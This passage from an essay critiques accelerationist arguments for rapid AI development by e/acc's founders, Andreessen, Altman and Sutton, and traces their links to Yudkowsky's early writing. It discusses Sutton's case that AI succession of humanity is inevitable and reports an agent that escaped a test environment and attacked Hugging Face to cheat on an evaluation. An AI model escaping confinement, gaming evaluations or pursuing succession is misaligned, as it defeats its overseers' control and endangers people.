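Here ΔS is the entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The theorem helps explain why broken eggs do not reassemble themselves. It only compares a process with its reverse, so it cannot show that a world that builds AI quickly is more likely than one that builds it slowly. England extended the result to compare different outcomes, but in his version an outcome's likelihood also depends on how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another, so the outcome that produces the most entropy is not necessarily the most likely.

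Even a sound law of this kind would only describe what tends to happen. A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls it a naturalistic fallacy to conclude that what tends to happen is good. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. According to the forum contributor, e/acc supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That reply abandons the moral claim and leaves the movement with nothing to do, since a process nobody can resist does not need help.

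Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument that does not depend on the physics. They think an economy is too complicated for any planner to model, so people do better by trying many things and keeping what works. This is close to the old claim about the prediction horizon, and it has the same problem as a case for speed, because someone who cannot foresee the effects of regulation cannot foresee the effects of acceleration either. They would answer that competition weeds out mistakes afterwards, so nobody needs to foresee them. That is true of a mistake that ruins one company, but if a hundred projects each have an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

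Andreessen relies almost entirely on markets. He argues that a seller who loses customers has to improve or go out of business, even if nobody involved means well. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. Yudkowsky's 1996 case depended on what the new minds would want, but in Andreessen's version their motives hardly matter, just as Adam Smith's butcher provides dinner out of self-interest. A commenter defending e/acc under the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the main disagreement was over "the inherently aligning behavior of markets".

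Markets discipline sellers because sellers need customers, but a superintelligence able to take what it wanted would not need any. Prices also leave out harm to bystanders unless courts or governments make someone pay for it. Nordhaus's figure shows who gained from past inventions, but it is little guide to the damage a new one might do. Andreessen's general answer is that more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones technology creates. His examples, the Green Revolution against starvation and vaccines against pandemics, are good ones, but in each case there were people left to work on the solution.

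Altman again makes the outcome depend on the AI's goals. His plan starts with solving the alignment problem, which he describes as getting AI systems to act on "what we collectively really want over the long-term". This aim is much closer to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition of 2004 than to anything in the 1996 essay. Companies would wait until alignment is solved before concentrating on making superintelligence cheap and preventing any single person, company or country from controlling it.

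Altman does not say how to solve alignment, or whether companies should stop if they reach superintelligence before solving it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accusing Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it will not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) goes further and takes Altman's thesis to be that AI is all upside. That is unfair, because he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and warns that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. He responds to such worries by saying that society is resilient and will correct its mistakes as it goes, which is reasonable if the mistakes are small and come slowly.

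### Whether people stay in charge

Altman expects the changes to come slowly. He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and that people living through the Singularity will find it manageable. Max More's Surge and Michael Lorrey's receding horizon were similar ideas. An exponential looks the same from every date. If computing power doubles every two years, for example, the next two years always add as much as all the years before them. But in the same essay Altman imagines AI helping researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, which would make research 10 or 120 times as fast. If each advance speeds up the next, growth can follow the runaway curve of the 1996 essay, which does not look the same from every date. Altman could reply that the need to build factories and data centres will limit the pace, but he also expects robots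 to build more robots and data centres to build more data centres.

Andreessen is more certain that people will keep control. He writes that they "will always be the masters of technology", and that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good machines become. Under this principle, someone who is better at everything still gains by paying others to do some of it, because their own time is worth more on other work. Economists accept this, but it doesn't limit how far wages can fall. If an AI could do in an hour, for a dollar, what takes a person a thousand hours, nobody would pay the person more than a tenth of a cent an hour for that work. Wages could stay much higher if computing power were scarce, since AI time would be expensive, but Andreessen wants intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", a phrase Altman also uses.

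Jezos and bayeslord do not promise that humans will stay in charge, and claim "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Jezos counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who believe that intelligence must leave biology behind to spread to the stars. Yudkowsky had also sided with the new minds ("I'm with Them"), but he expected them to have excellent reasons for whatever they did. The *Notes* instead offer the reassurance that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence that consciousness is a competitive advantage, and a conscious AI could still kill everyone. The LessWrong commenter reports that Jezos does not expect this to happen, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That is a reason to hope it will not happen, but it makes the outcome less likely only if value somehow influences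 events, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believed at 17.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AIs, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. His premises were that no organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The first premise is the weakest, because countries that disagree about nearly everything can still agree to ban one thing. The argument also includes no date, so it cannot show that sooner is better.

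Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, and noted that succession could lead to many different futures. Sutton encouraged people to think positively about it and suggested they could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. He described the change as one of the great stages of the universe, a shift from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that intelligent beings design. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He added that someone in Russia in the 1900s who wanted change should have asked what kind.

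Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over world events, that he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad", and that humans should not feel entitled to the future because they got here first. These are fair points against someone with a detailed plan for the universe, but Patel wanted much less than that. He compared AIs to children, whose parents should not choose their careers but can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, a question Yudkowsky had relied on superintelligence to answer. Sutton then largely agreed with Patel, and added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". It is hard to see how succession can be both voluntary and inevitable if some people refuse, as Chris Wolcomb did on the Extropians list in 1999.

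### Reasons for hurrying

Andreessen gives the most direct reason, writing that slowing AI will cost lives and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This repeats Yudkowsky's appeal to the daily death toll and adds an accusation. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who wants to slow down AI in medicine. Someone can favour new drugs and safer cars, two of Andreessen's examples, and still oppose building a superintelligence. Andreessen's defenders can reply that the same general-purpose systems now write software and help with medical research, so limiting the most capable ones would slow medicine too.

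That reply does show that delay does harm, but Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay. If slowing AI is murder because it leaves some people to die, then rushing it is also murder if it raises the risk of killing everyone. Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto, and Andreessen responded by blocking him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen's firm, a16z, reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast discussion, on 1 January 2026.

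Jezos and bayeslord think that trying to keep humanity and civilisation in their current state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". They may be right, but few people who want to slow AI want everything else to stop changing, and a civilisation could keep growing and changing for a century without building its successor.

Sutton seems in no great hurry. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and thinks the result will be an "unalloyed good". He was less confident with Patel, conceding that succession could turn out badly. He objects to control, and in *The future of AI*, an abstract for a February 2026 talk, Sutton (2026) opposed "centralized control based on fear/safety" and called AI the universe's inevitable next step. He wants "decentralized cooperation" instead, which BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized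 control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes as people or machines with different goals working together because all of them benefit.

Cooperation of this kind lasts only while each side has something the other needs, and people might have little to offer a superintelligence. Sutton could answer that AIs with different goals would need rules for dealing with one another, and that the same rules could protect people. Perhaps they could, but the AIs might also leave people out of those rules, just as humans have property laws that don't let cattle own land.

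Altman favors going ahead because of how much people stand to gain, and by 2026 he was describing the Singularity as already under way. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself, and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down. The shutdown is reassuring, but the agent's lack of self-set goals is less so, because Bostrom's park-bench superintelligence is also carrying out a task that somebody gave it.

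### Who read the early essays

These resemblances do not show that the later advocates got their ideas from Yudkowsky. The clearest evidence that the essay influenced someone who went on to build AI comes from George Hotz, a programmer who became known at 17 for unlocking the first iPhone. *Five links that shaped how I think* (Hotz, 2023) includes version 1.2.5 of Yudkowsky's essay. In a conference biography written soon after Hotz moved into AI, USENIX describes the field as "the last problem humanity will ever have to solve", which sounds much like I. J. Good, and reports that Hotz thought "we have about 19 years left on this planet". None of this shows that he accepted the case for speed or took up AI because of the essay.

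Altman was influenced by Yudkowsky's work more generally. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes him as also calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. But OpenAI was founded in 2015, more than a decade after Yudkowsky gave up the case for speed, so Altman was probably responding to Yudkowsky's later warnings, which could persuade an ambitious reader that superintelligence was possible and that it mattered a great deal who built it.

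The Spectator credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. In the forum discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one contributor says that the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit gave two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the chance to pitch the company to the investor Peter Thiel. So the institute, which was founded to build superintelligence quickly, did help to speed up AI, but by then it was warning about the dangers.

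Legg had also worked for Ben Goertzel, and the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg* records a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize for his doctoral work. But EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) traces his best-known forecast, an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, to Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2008, Legg and Yudkowsky argued about whether a careful project could finish first, and both already took the danger seriously.

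The founders of e/acc describe Yudkowsky's side as their opponents. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos recalled that he and his friends met on Twitter and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the Extropian lists felt at home in the movement because it covered everything the lists used to discuss, but similar interests do not prove that e/acc descends from the lists. Jezos and bayeslord credit the philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

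404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports that Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's leaders. His list of "patron saints" includes both of them, along with Land, Kurzweil and Friedrich Hayek, but not Yudkowsky, Vinge or More. The Extropians also admired Hayek, so Andreessen could share their faith in markets without having read their work.
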